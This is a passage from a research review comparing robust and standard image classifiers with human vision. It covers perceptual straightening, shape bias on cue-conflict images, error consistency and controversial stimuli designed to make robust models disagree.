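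A straight path makes prediction easy, because repeating the last step gives the next frame. Repeating the last step in position correctly gives 4, but in pixels it gives (0, −1, 2), which isn't a possible picture. The *perceptual straightening* hypothesis is that the visual system turns the crooked pixel paths of natural movies into straighter ones, which would help with prediction.

Experimenters can't observe a person's representation directly, so they estimate its curvature from how well the person tells frames apart. They show three frames in succession, with the middle one identical to the first or the last, and ask which is the odd one out. Frames that people confuse must lie close together in perception. The distance between two frames far apart in the sequence equals the sum of the steps between them if the path is straight, and is shorter if the path is curved. Natural movies were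 straighter in perception than in pixels, while artificial sequences that fade from the first frame to the last, which are perfectly straight in pixels, were curved in perception.

*Primary visual cortex straightens natural video trajectories* reported that neural populations in V1 also tend to straighten natural movies. *The second visual area straightens natural video trajectories* (Nguyen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared V1 with V2 in two macaques watching 16 movies. Relative to the pixels, the median change in curvature was −2.7° in V1 and −10.5° in V2. In people watching six movies, it was −45.7° at the centre of gaze and −40.4° in the periphery. Straightening seems to build up over several stages of vision.

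### What adversarial training does to the path

In *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations*, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023) showed many networks the 12 short natural movies from the original human experiment. In standard image classifiers, the path traced by a movie's frames was, on average, more curved just before the final answer than in pixels. Every adversarially trained classifier had a straighter path there than its standard counterpart, and most had a straighter path than the pixels. The effect appeared in both convolutional networks and transformers.

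Toosi and Issa (2023), in *Brain-like representational straightening of natural movies in robust feedforward neural networks*, measured the curvature through the layers of ResNet-50. Many networks straighten movies slightly in their earliest layers, but among the image classifiers tested, only those with robust training continued to do so in later layers. Toosi and Issa also tested networks that Cohen and others (2019) had trained on images with random Gaussian noise. The table gives the mean of their results for 11 movies.

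| Training of ResNet-50 | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Mean change in curvature from pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.4% | +4° |
| Adversarial, L∞ 4/255 | 62.8% | −9° |
| Adversarial, L∞ 8/255 | 48.3% | −12° |
| Adversarial, L2 3 | 58.5% | −16° |
| Random noise, strength 0.25 | 39.4% | −8° |
| Random noise, strength 0.5 | 23.8% | −14° |
| Random noise, strength 1 | 10.6% | −20° |

The results behind these averages varied widely between movies. The standard network made a movie of leaves 59° straighter than in pixels and a movie of a prairie 50° more curved. The network adversarially trained at an L2 budget of 3 had lower curvature than the standard one for all 11 movies, a shift in the direction of human perception, but it still made the prairie 30° more curved than in pixels.

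Random noise worked here, although it had given little benefit for metamers. The amount of noise may explain the difference. In the metamer experiments, Feather and colleagues used random perturbations the same size as the adversarial ones. If the noise strengths in the table are standard deviations on the 0–1 pixel scale, even the weakest noise has an L2 size of about 97, more than thirty times the usual limit in adversarial training.

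Toosi and Issa also tested whether a straight line in the representation corresponds to a plausible movie. They took weighted averages of the representations of the first and last frames, then synthesized an image to match each average. The images from robust networks looked more like the real frames in between than those from a standard network, which looked like a blurry fade. For a movie of water, a structural similarity score, which is 1 for identical images, was 0.47 with the standard ResNet-50 and 0.76 with the one trained at an L2 budget of 3.

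Layers that straightened movies more also tended to predict V1 better. The best-fitting layers reduced curvature by about 10°, the same amount measured in earlier V1 recordings. Nguyen and colleagues' newer estimate for V1 is only 2.7°, so this match may not hold up. They used different movies and recordings, which could explain some of the gap.

### Straight paths from other sources

A low curvature doesn't require human-like features. Suppose we blur the moving dot by adding half its brightness to the pixel on each side. On a row five pixels wide, the frames become (½, 1, ½, 0, 0), (0, ½, 1, ½, 0) and (0, 0, ½, 1, ½). Blurring only discards detail, yet it lowers the curvature from 120° to 76°. The noise-trained network with the straightest paths in the table misclassifies nine in ten photographs, perhaps partly because it learned from noisy images and was tested on images without noise.

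Blur alone can't explain why people and robust networks straighten movies. Blur is linear, so it would leave a fade from one frame to another straight, but both people and robust networks make such fades more curved. This shared effect doesn't show that the networks closely match people, because many nonlinear systems would also curve a fade.

Harrington and colleagues had mixed results with biological front ends. Hand-built filters modelled on early vision straightened movies progressively, and more than adversarial training did. But when such filters formed the first stage of a trained network, VOneNet, the path became strongly curved again in later layers. Part of the increase in curvature came from random noise that VOneNet adds to imitate neurons, and part remained when they switched the noise off.

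VOneNet resists attacks better than an ordinary network, so resistance to attacks doesn't guarantee straight paths. Networks that tolerate blurred or shifted images didn't straighten movies to the same degree either. Harrington and colleagues attribute straightening to adversarial training, but Toosi and Issa found that training with noise can also produce it. The task matters too. Adversarially trained networks that label every pixel of a scene still made paths more curved than the input, perhaps because their output has to change whenever something moves.

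Training on movies can also lead networks to straighten them. *Straightening of Natural Visual Sequences in Video DNNs* (Zonneveld, Mettes and Groen, 2025) tested 19 networks trained to recognize actions, using 1,102 three-second videos. Several of the 13 convolutional networks straightened the videos in their late layers without adversarial training, but none of the six transformers did. The paper also cites evidence that transformers match people's errors better than convolutional networks do, so a model can do well on one comparison with people and badly on another. *Straightening of natural videos through local temporal integration* (Zonneveld, Mettes and Groen, 2026) traces the straightening to learned operations that combine neighbouring moments in time.

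*Pixel-level Scene Understanding in One Token* (2026) reports that a network trained without labels to record what is where in a scene produces smooth paths. In *Learning predictable and robust neural representations by straightening image sequences*, Niu, Savin and Simoncelli (2024) trained networks directly for straight paths and found that this made recognition more robust.

### Finding the changes on which models disagree

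Triplets and movies both use images that researchers chose without regard to where the models differ. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, instead calculate which small changes would best separate a set of models. For a photograph *x*, a model's sensitivity to a small change *u* is how far its representation moves:

$$d(u)=\|J(x)\,u\|$$

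As in the steering experiments, *J*(*x*) records how much each feature changes with each pixel. For two models *A* and *B*, the method finds the pair of changes *u* and *v* that maximizes

$$\left|\log\frac{d_A(u)}{d_B(u)}-\log\frac{d_A(v)}{d_B(v)}\right|.$$

Suppose that a standard network has a sensitivity of 1 to shape and 3 to texture, and a robust network has sensitivities of 0.5 and 0.25. The standard network is 2 times as sensitive to shape and 12 times as sensitive to texture, so the expression equals log(12/2), or about 1.8. If the robust network were half as sensitive as the standard one to both, the expression would be zero. The method therefore ignores robust networks' lower overall sensitivity and compares only their relative sensitivity to different features.

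In the example, the standard network predicts that the smallest texture change people can see is a third the size of the smallest shape change they can see, while the robust network predicts that it is twice the size. An experimenter could measure both thresholds in people and see which prediction is closer. With more than two models, the method looks for the two changes that maximize the variance of log(*d*(*u*)/*d*(*v*)) across the models, so the number of changes to test doesn't grow with the number of models.

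The researchers applied this method to layers of standard and robust AlexNets and ResNet-50s, using 100 photographs. The resulting changes grouped the networks by training, not by architecture. Most layers of the standard networks were relatively more sensitive to what looked like unstructured noise, while most layers of the robust networks were relatively more sensitive to smooth changes in patches of colour and to shading around edges. Training on photographs with altered textures had no comparable effect, and networks trained that way still grouped by architecture.

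This is direct evidence that adversarial training changes which small differences affect a network most. It doesn't yet show that the new sensitivities are closer to human ones, because Feather and colleagues haven't measured people's thresholds for these changes. The calculation also holds only for very small changes to each photograph, so it can't replace triplets for comparing images that differ in pose or in the number of objects.

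## Shape bias and patterns of error

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether observers name objects by shape or by texture, which similarity judgments don't show. It used *cue-conflict images*, which have the shape of one category and the texture of another. One shows a cat with the skin of an elephant. People still see a cat, but a standard ResNet-50 gives its highest probability, 64%, to "Indian elephant".

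### The cue-conflict test

The researchers began with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten from each of 16 categories such as cat, clock and truck. They also collected 48 texture pictures, three per category. The animal textures were mostly patches of skin or fur, and the textures for man-made objects showed many copies side by side, such as rows of bottles. The four networks in the study classified all of these pictures correctly. The researchers then made 1,280 cue-conflict images by combining pairs of object and texture pictures through *style transfer*, which adjusts an image until its features match the layout of the object picture and the overall statistics of the texture picture.

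People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and clicked on one of 16 category icons. The instructions told them to choose the category they saw and that no answer was right or wrong. The *shape bias* counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}}$$

In 80 of the images, both cues come from the same category, and excluding these leaves 1,200. Suppose a network assigns 150 of them to the shape category, 525 to the texture category and 525 to some other category. Its shape bias is 150/675, or 22%. If its texture answers fell to 50 while its shape answers stayed at 150, its shape bias would rise to 75%.

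People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for the standard ResNet-50. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% (VGG-16) to 42.9% (AlexNet).

Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on silhouettes and line drawings, which remove the texture, and the networks did much worse than people on both. But the networks had learned from photographs, so they might have failed because the pictures were unfamiliar, whatever cue they normally relied on. This is why the researchers also set shape against texture in cue-conflict images, whose statistics are closer to those of photographs.

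### How adversarial training changes shape bias

Chen and colleagues ran the same test on three pairs of networks. Adversarial training at an L2 budget of 3 raised the shape bias from 26% to 65% in AlexNet, from 25% to 66% in GoogLeNet and from 22% to 70% in ResNet-50. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared five ResNet-50s that differed in the strength of their adversarial training. Shape bias rose with each increase in training strength. Of the 52 networks in the study, the robust ones had a higher shape bias than nearly all the others, but a lower one than people.

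Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023) ran the broadest test in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*. They used ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and a wider ResNet-50 from Salman and colleagues' collection, trained at nine L2 budgets from 0.01 to 5 and five L∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. They added three sizes of XCiT, a vision transformer, trained at an L∞ budget of 4/255. To compare the two norms, they paired budgets that reduced clean accuracy by about the same amount, such as an L2 budget of 3 and an L∞ budget of 4/255.

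Gavrikov and colleagues report the share of all cue-conflict images for which a network names the shape, not the ratio defined above. This share rose with the training budget under both norms. Training at 4/255 raised it from 17% to 43% in ResNet-50, from 20% to 42% in ResNet-18 and from 26% to 47% in the smallest XCiT. The largest robust XCiT reached 49%. People named the shape for 78% of the images. Their shape bias was 95.9%, which implies that they named neither cue for about a fifth of the images.

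The number of shape answers more than doubled in the convolutional networks, so adversarial training does not raise the ratio only by reducing texture answers. Some of the extra shape answers may still result from the weaker response to texture, because a network that no longer responds to elephant skin can answer "cat" even if its response to the cat's shape is no stronger than before.

The researchers argue that the shift occurs because adversarial training makes a network rely less on high spatial frequencies, the fine detail that carries texture, and more on low ones, the coarse patterns that carry overall shape. This agrees with the smoother filters that Chen and colleagues found in two of their three robust networks.

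Chen and colleagues examined the hidden units and found that, after adversarial training, many detected simpler features, such as colours and textures, instead of whole objects. The units of the robust networks did not strongly favour either shape or texture, and units that responded to textures also helped the network classify by shape. So a network can have a high shape bias as a whole without containing many units that detect shapes.

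### Accuracy on distorted images

If people recognize distorted pictures well because they rely on shape, a network with a higher shape bias should also recognize them better. Geirhos and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 17 sets of altered images, which 90 people also classified in a laboratory. The five robust ResNet-50s did worse as their adversarial training got stronger. Rotating pictures by 90 degrees lowered their accuracy by 50%.

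Gavrikov and colleagues used the same 17 sets and left out conditions in which people averaged 20% or less. The table gives some of their results for ResNet-50, as the percentage of correct answers. For cue-conflict and stylized images, the correct answer is the category of the shape.

| Images | People | Standard | Robust (L2 3) | Robust (L∞ 4/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-conflict | 78 | 17 | 44 | 43 |
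| Silhouettes | 75 | 48 | 61 | 59 |
| Line drawings made by an edge detector | 87 | 24 | 26 | 26 |
| Sketches | 92 | 61 | 59 | 61 |
| Stylized (texture of a painting) | 47 | 34 | 42 | 43 |
| Local detail displaced (eidolon I) | 61 | 49 | 66 | 64 |
| Altered contrast | 66 | 84 | 32 | 29 |
| Uniform noise | 55 | 38 | 26 | 26 |
| Rotated | 85 | 74 | 64 | 64 |
| High frequencies only | 46 | 34 | 26 | 31 |

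ResNet-50's mean accuracy over all 17 sets fell only from 54.5% to about 53%, because gains on some sets made up for losses on others. The smallest XCiT's fell further, from 68.9% to 60.6%. Its standard version had outscored people on several sets, including pictures with only high frequencies left.

The largest loss is on contrast, where the standard ResNet-50 does better than people and the robust one does much worse. These contrast changes are far outside the training budget. If the colour values of a photograph have a standard deviation of 0.25 on the 0–1 scale, halving its contrast moves it an L2 distance of about 48, sixteen times the usual budget of 3. Adversarial training may even hurt at that distance, since a network that has learned to ignore small differences between pixels could also ignore most of a faint picture. The loss under noise fits Subramanian and colleagues' finding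 that noise at many spatial frequencies disrupts robust networks.

Gavrikov and colleagues propose a more general rule. They argue that adversarial training hurts accuracy on image sets whose frequency content differs from that of ordinary photographs, and can help on sets where it is similar. The rule fits the results for contrast, noise and high-frequency images, where training hurts, and for cue-conflict and eidolon images, where it helps. It fits the line drawings poorly. Their frequency content is very unlike a photograph's, yet adversarial training left ResNet-50's accuracy on them about the same and raised ResNet-18's from 18% to 28%. They acknowledge other exceptions, such as stylized images, on which adversarial training improved the convolutional networks but made the transformer worse.

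Networks trained with an L∞ budget did better on images with mostly high frequencies, while those trained with an L2 budget did better on blurred images and some of the eidolon distortions. The choice of norm made almost no difference on cue-conflict images.

### Which images observers get wrong

Two observers with the same accuracy may fail on different images, which suggests that they recognize objects in different ways. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency, the measure that Parthasarathy and colleagues used for their AlexNets. It depends on the observed agreement *c*<sub>obs</sub>, which is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong, and on the agreement *c*<sub>exp</sub> expected from independent observers with the same accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂:

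$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Suppose one observer is right on 80% of images and the other on 70%. By chance they would both be right on 56% and both wrong on 6%, so the expected agreement is 0.62. If they actually agree on 70% of the images, κ is (0.70 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62), or about 0.21. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means the observers fail on exactly the same images.

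Shape bias gives little information about κ because it counts answers over the whole set, regardless of which images received them. Suppose two observers each see 100 cue-conflict images and name the shape for 60, the texture for 20 and something else for 20. Both have a shape bias of 75%. If they miss the shape in the same 40 images, κ is 1. If one misses it in the first 40 and the other in the last 40, they agree only on the 20 in between. The expected agreement is 0.52, so κ is (0.20 − 0.52)/0.48, or −0.67.

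The average κ between two people on the cue-conflict images was 0.331. It was 0.068 between a person and a standard ResNet-50, and 0.080 between a person and AlexNet, an older and less accurate network. CORnet-S, which was designed to imitate the ventral stream, had a κ of 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50. The study included no adversarially trained networks, but it included some trained on stylized photographs. As shape bias rose from 21% to 35% and 81%, κ with people rose from 0.068 to 0.098 and 0.195.

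Unequal accuracies limit κ. Two observers with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ can agree on at most a fraction 1 − |*p*₁ − *p*₂| of the images. On average, people named the shape for 78% of the cue-conflict images and ResNet-50 for 18%, so their agreement can't exceed about 0.40. Chance alone would produce agreement of 0.32. The highest possible κ is therefore about 0.12, and the measured 0.068 is more than half of that. Much of the gap between 0.068 and 0.331 comes from the network naming the shape so rarely, which was already clear from its shape bias. A network that names the shape for 44% of the images, like the robust ResNet-50, could reach a κ of about 0.37.

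For robust networks, Gavrikov and colleagues give error consistency with people averaged over the 17 sets:

| Network | Mean accuracy, standard | Mean accuracy, robust (L∞ 4/255) | κ with people, standard | κ with people, robust (L∞ 4/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 51.0% | 47.5% | 0.186 | 0.226 |
| ResNet-50 | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.179 | 0.247 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 57.3% | 55.4% | 0.192 | 0.240 |
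| XCiT, smallest | 68.9% | 60.6% | 0.195 | 0.241 |

Adversarial training made every network less accurate on these images but made its errors more like people's. Most of the gain in similarity must come from images other than the cue-conflict ones. Even if the robust ResNet-50 matched people on the cue-conflict set as well as people match each other, the set would add only about 0.015 to the average, whereas the total gain is 0.068. This is some of the better behavioural evidence for robust networks, because nothing in their training rewards them for failing on the images that people fail on.

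But the gain is modest. If the κ of 0.43 that Parthasarathy and colleagues reported between people applies to these pictures, adversarial training closed about a quarter of the gap between ResNet-50's κ with people and that figure. In their comparison of AlexNets, it raised κ by only 0.011. Larger robust models don't reliably have a higher κ, since the largest robust XCiT had a lower κ (0.227) than the two smaller ones.

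### High shape bias without adversarial training

Adversarial training raises shape bias, but some other methods raise it further. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues gave every ImageNet photograph the texture of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, compared with the 70% that Chen and colleagues measured after adversarial training. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60.2%, 16 points lower than a standard network's. Training on both kinds of picture and then fine-tuning on ordinary ones gave an accuracy of 76.7%, slightly higher than the standard network's.

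The network trained on stylized pictures also handled almost every distortion Geirhos and colleagues tried better than the standard network did, including noise and changes of contrast, although its training included none of them. Adversarially trained networks with a similar shape bias were worse than standard ones at handling both noise and changes of contrast, so a high shape bias alone doesn't make a network tolerate distortion. In Feather and colleagues' metamer tests, by contrast, adversarial training helped and training on stylized pictures didn't.

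Training set size and architecture also matter. In the 2021 comparison, vision transformers had a higher shape bias than most standard convolutional networks, and the best of them, trained on 14 million images, was more accurate than people on average across the 17 test sets. Most networks made errors that were similar to each other's and different from people's, but training on much more data often made their errors more human-like.

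Models that combine vision with language have moved further toward shape. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested chatbots that accept images, including versions of LLaVA, Gemini and GPT-4V. When asked to pick a category from a list, the models had shape biases between 52.9% and 73.8%. CLIP's image encoder, which many of them use to process images, has a shape bias of about 60%. The highest shape bias was a little above that of Chen and colleagues' robust ResNet-50, even though the chatbots' developers weren't training them to resist image attacks.

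Gavrikov and colleagues also found that rewording the question to ask about shape or texture could shift one model's shape bias between 49% and 72%, with little effect on how often it named one of the two cues. The model's weights and the images stayed the same, so its visual features must have contained enough of both cues to support either answer, and the shape bias reflected which cue the language part selected.

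By the time of that study, only image-generative classifiers, which Jaini and others tested in 2024, had reached the human level of shape bias. These classifiers use a text-to-image generator to classify a picture by finding the category name under which the generator best accounts for it. The models with the highest shape biases are therefore trained completely differently from robust networks. A robust network's shape bias of 65% to 70% was remarkable next to the standard networks of 2018, but it is no longer unusual.

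### Preference for shape and the ability to use it

All of these scores are limited because they measure a network's preference between two cues and not its ability to use either. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that names 8% of shapes and 2% of textures. It has the same shape bias as a network that names 80% of shapes and 20% of textures.

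They also criticize the images, because style transfer doesn't control how strongly each cue comes through, and one of the cues is hard to see in some pictures. When 88 people tried to name the cues, they agreed fairly well about the shapes (0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly about the textures (0.29). Part of the human preference for shape could therefore reflect textures that people couldn't identify. Restricting the choice of labels also affects the results. With all 1,000 ImageNet categories available, standard convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of the images on average and the texture in 21%. The usual restriction to the benchmark's categories raised these figures to 20% and 30%.

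Kim and colleagues built a replacement that shows each cue by itself. It has 6,000 images from 20 categories, ten that people recognize mainly by shape, such as hourglass, and ten that they recognize mainly by texture, such as brain coral. Each network ranks all of its categories for every image, and its sensitivity to a cue is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i},$$

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is the rank of the correct category for image *i* and *N* is the number of images. A network that ranks the correct answer 1st, 2nd and 100th on three images scores (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3, or 0.50. Because shape and texture get separate scores, a network can be good at both or bad at both.

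On the old cue-conflict images, 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50s had a stronger shape bias than the baseline (*p* = 0.00005). On the new images, the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.49), and adversarial training didn't raise sensitivity to either cue.

This is a serious challenge to the claim that adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape, but the argument is partly circular. Kim and colleagues assumed that adversarial training shouldn't change the preference for shape, and they count the null result as evidence that their test works. Without that assumption, the result doesn't prove that the older test was wrong. The 12 networks also differed in the strength of their adversarial training, so pooling them could hide a change that appears only in the most robust ones.

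Other experiments without conflicting cues gave mixed results. Chen and colleagues converted photographs to pure black and white, which removes most of the texture. They compared each robust network with a standard one, using only photographs that both had classified correctly, so that the robust network's lower clean accuracy didn't count against it. The robust ResNet-50 recognized 54% of the converted pictures and the standard one 17%. On silhouettes, the scores were 22% and 4%. The robust GoogLeNet did only one percentage point better than the standard one on the black-and-white pictures. In Gavrikov and colleagues' table, robust ResNet-50s do better than standard ones on silhouettes but hardly any better on line drawings, where they get about a quarter right and people get 87%.

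This may be because silhouettes and black-and-white pictures consist of large uniform areas, which a network can still use when it ignores fine detail, whereas line drawings have only thin edges. If so, adversarial training helps networks use coarse form but does not give them the human ability to recognize an object from its contours.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, go further and dispute that standard networks depend on texture. They point out that style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, which favors texture in networks that pool evidence from the whole picture. The icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them toward shape. Instead of using style transfer, they weakened one cue at a time in otherwise normal photographs and measured how much of the original accuracy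 remained. They tested 20 people and a range of networks on 800 photographs in 16 categories.

In tests by Burgert and colleagues, a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up the overall shape. With a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up parts such as a head or a wheel, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. They conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape. Better training recipes raised ResNet-50's 28% to 62% without changing its architecture. The researchers chose most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence, which may have affected how its losses compare with people's.

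On this measure, becoming more human means depending less on the intact arrangement of small parts, and adversarial training seems to increase that dependence. Chen and colleagues had shuffled photographs on 2 × 2, 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 grids. Averaged over the three grids, the standard ResNet-50 still recognized 58% of the images and the robust one 34%, with similar losses in AlexNet and GoogLeNet. The team reasonably took this as further evidence that robust networks rely on shape, but people, who have the strongest shape bias of all, can still recognize most shuffled pictures. The two experiments used different photographs and numbers of categories, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. A fair test would show robust networks and people the same shuffled images.

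## Where robust models and people draw category boundaries

Experimenters chose cue-conflict pictures, silhouettes and shuffled photographs because they expected models and people to differ on them. A model's category boundaries could also differ from people's in ways nobody thought to test, and ordinary photographs are unlikely to reveal this, because two classifiers that are both very accurate on photographs must agree on most of them. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) gives the example of a network that tells pets from wild animals by traces of the camera, which works because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. The network's answers would look like a person's on ordinary test photographs.

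Adversarial training extends the training data only to a small neighbourhood around each photograph. An L∞ budget of 4/255 lets each colour value vary within a window about 3% as wide as its full range. For images with 150,528 colour values, the neighbourhoods of a million photographs together make up less than one part in 10<sup>226,000</sup> of all possible images. Nearly all the remaining images are static, which people wouldn't put in any category. But they also include every drawing, cartoon and strange hybrid that people can name, and the training objective doesn't directly constrain a model's answers on them.

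Suppose every photograph of a cat has a shape value of 2 and a texture value of 2, and every photograph of a dog has −2 for both. Model 1 classifies images by the sign of the shape value, and model 2 by the sign of the texture value. Both classify every photograph correctly, even after any perturbation of size 1, so both have a robust accuracy of 100% for perturbations of that size. But they disagree on an image with a shape value of 2 and a texture value of −2, which model 1 classifies as a cat and model 2 as a dog. A person's answer for that image shows which model is closer to human vision, at least for that image.

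### Images designed to split two models

Golan and colleagues call such an image a *controversial stimulus*. To make one, a researcher picks two models and two categories, A and B, and searches for the image *x* that achieves

$$\max_x\;\big[\log p_1(A\mid x)+\log p_2(B\mid x)\big],$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that the two models assign. The sum can't exceed zero, and it gets close to zero only if model 1 is nearly certain of A and model 2 is nearly certain of B. The search can fail, for example if both models assign exactly the same images to A and B.

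An ordinary adversarial attack assumes that the perturbation leaves the true category unchanged. A controversial stimulus doesn't need this assumption, because two models classify it differently and no human answer can agree with both. Skrill and colleagues' synthetic sounds followed the same principle. Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte recommend this approach for brain research in general in their *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* review, *Making models disagree to learn how brains compute* (2026). The Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* notice summarizes the review.

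### Digits and small photographs

Golan and colleagues compared nine models that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and seven that classify CIFAR-10 photographs. They started each image from random noise and changed its pixels until two models classified it differently with high confidence. Thirty people then rated 720 such images for the digit models, and two other groups of 30 each rated 420 CIFAR-10 images. Participants judged how likely each category was to be present, so they could also reject all of them.

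Images that two standard networks classified differently usually looked meaningless to people. Even a network that had also been trained on pictures without digits confidently classified these images as digits. When one of the two digit networks had been adversarially trained with an L2 budget, the images showed traces of a digit, and people tended to see the digit that the robust network predicted. In the CIFAR-10 images, the robust networks' categories were easier to make out. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports that people tended to agree with robust models over standard ones, but that images on which two robust models disagreed were often unrecognizable.

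Overall, other models predicted people's ratings better than the robust models did. On digits, the best model uses a separate image generator for each digit and picks the digit whose generator accounts best for the image. On CIFAR-10, the best model was a classifier that had also learned which images are probable, followed by the two robust networks. Its lead came from the ordinary photographs; on the controversial images alone, it did not differ significantly from the robust networks. No model predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of the other participants' ratings did.

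Confidently assigning a category to meaningless static is clearly unlike human vision, but it's a poor test of where a model draws the boundary between two categories. These classifiers learn to tell cats from horses, and most aren't trained to reject images that contain neither.

### Four robust ImageNet classifiers

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, the researchers dealt with this problem by searching only among images that contain object-like forms. They used BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, which turns 128 random numbers and a choice of category into a picture. The four classifiers were two convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L), all trained at an L∞ budget of 4/255. The procedure was:

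1. Choose two of the classifiers, and assign each a different target from eight ImageNet categories, such as lion and race car.
2. Generate 22 images from different random numbers and different mixtures of the two categories.
3. Score each image with the objective above.
4. Move the search toward the inputs that scored best and generate 22 more, for up to 500 rounds.
5. Run the search eight times from different starting points and keep the three most controversial images.

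The search produced 1,008 images across six pairs of classifiers and 56 ordered pairs of categories. A few combinations needed extra runs. The search uses only the classifiers' output probabilities, so it doesn't depend on whether their gradients are informative.

Sixty people each judged 168 of the images online without a time limit, and ten people judged each image. They chose between the two target categories and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. A model's answer was whichever of the two categories it gave the higher score.

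| Who predicts a person's answer | Images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four models | 504 designed to split it from another model | 48.6–51.3% |
| Majority of the other nine people | the same | 85.0–86.8% |
| Each of the four models | 504 designed to split two of the others | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust models | all 1,008 | 67.3% on average |
| Another individual person | all 1,008 | 81.3% |

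Confusing pictures can't explain the low figures in the first row. On images where all ten people gave the same answer, the four models still agreed with them only 45.3–54.5% of the time. When people said they were certain, the models agreed with them on 48.0–52.6% of trials, while the majority answer among other viewers matched theirs on 92.6–93.5%.

A second score gave more weight to answers in which the model and the person were both confident. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. The two convolutional networks scored slightly above zero (0.10 for ResNet-101 and 0.15 for ConvNeXt-L), so their confidence was weakly related to people's judgments. The transformers' scores did not differ significantly from zero.

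### Whether the images force chance agreement

The design partly determines the figures near 50%. The two models compared on each image always give opposite answers, so every human answer matches exactly one of them. Agreement across the four models must therefore average about 50%, however people answer.

The design doesn't force each model to score 50%. If one of the four drew category boundaries where people do, it would agree with people about 86% of the time, and the other three would average about 38%. The researchers confirmed this with a simulation in which each model in turn determined the choices of 60 artificial participants, with as much random variation as the real participants. That model scored 85.5–87.9% on the images designed to distinguish it from the others. None of the four models came close to that score with the real participants.

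This rules out a match between people and any one of the four models, but it doesn't show that all four are far from human. If each model differed from people only in a few rare places, and all to a similar degree, the search would target those places, and each model would still be wrong on about half of its images.

The images designed for other models give a better idea of the gap between models and people. On these images, the four models scored 64.6–72.0%, and none of the 17 further models, all from RobustBench, scored above 73.2%. The 17 models averaged 17 points above the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 31 points for agreement between two people. Much of the disagreement in the first row of the table is therefore specific to the targeted model, as are many of the invariances behind metamers, but a substantial gap remains when the images target other models. These images are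 still unusual, since at least two robust models classify each one differently, and agreement on ordinary photographs would be much higher.

Across the 17 models, agreement with people did not correlate significantly with clean accuracy, robust accuracy or number of weights. The six correlations, three for each of two measures of agreement, ranged from −0.31 to 0.15. With only 17 models, a correlation would need to reach nearly 0.5 to be significant, even before correcting for multiple tests, so the analysis could have missed a modest relationship. Still, there is no sign that models higher on the leaderboard draw boundaries closer to people's.

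The experiment included no standard networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training improved or worsened the boundaries. Golan and colleagues' results suggest that standard networks would have done worse. All the models were trained with the same L∞ budget, and Gaziv and colleagues found that L∞-trained networks were much less effective than L2-trained ones at shifting people toward a target category. Networks trained at the usual L2 budget of 3 might therefore agree with people more often. The images also come from one generator and eight categories, and people might use different cues for the generator's strange hybrids than for photographs.

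As with metamers, nobody can design such images for a particular person's visual system, and if they could, that person's performance might also fall to chance. This doesn't affect the comparison with the 17 other models, since nobody designed the images for them either.

### When the object changes and the answer doesn't

*Excessive invariance* is the opposite failure to an ordinary adversarial example: people see a different object, but the model's answer stays the same.

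Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, demonstrated the failure with an invertible network, which can run backwards to turn its final activations into an image. On ImageNet, only 1,000 of those activations determine the network's answer. The researchers combined those 1,000 activations from one photograph with the remaining activations from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 categories as the first. The network was about as accurate as a ResNet-18, and a gradient search found similar images for a standard ResNet-152.

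They attribute the problem partly to the usual training loss, which stops rewarding a network for using more evidence once a few features predict the labels. To test this, they added one pixel to each MNIST training digit, whose position gave away the label. A ResNet made no errors on the training images but misclassified 74% of test digits without the pixel, because it had learned to ignore the digit itself. A new loss that discourages the network from leaving category information in activations it doesn't use for classification cut the invertible network's error on this test from 57% to 35%.

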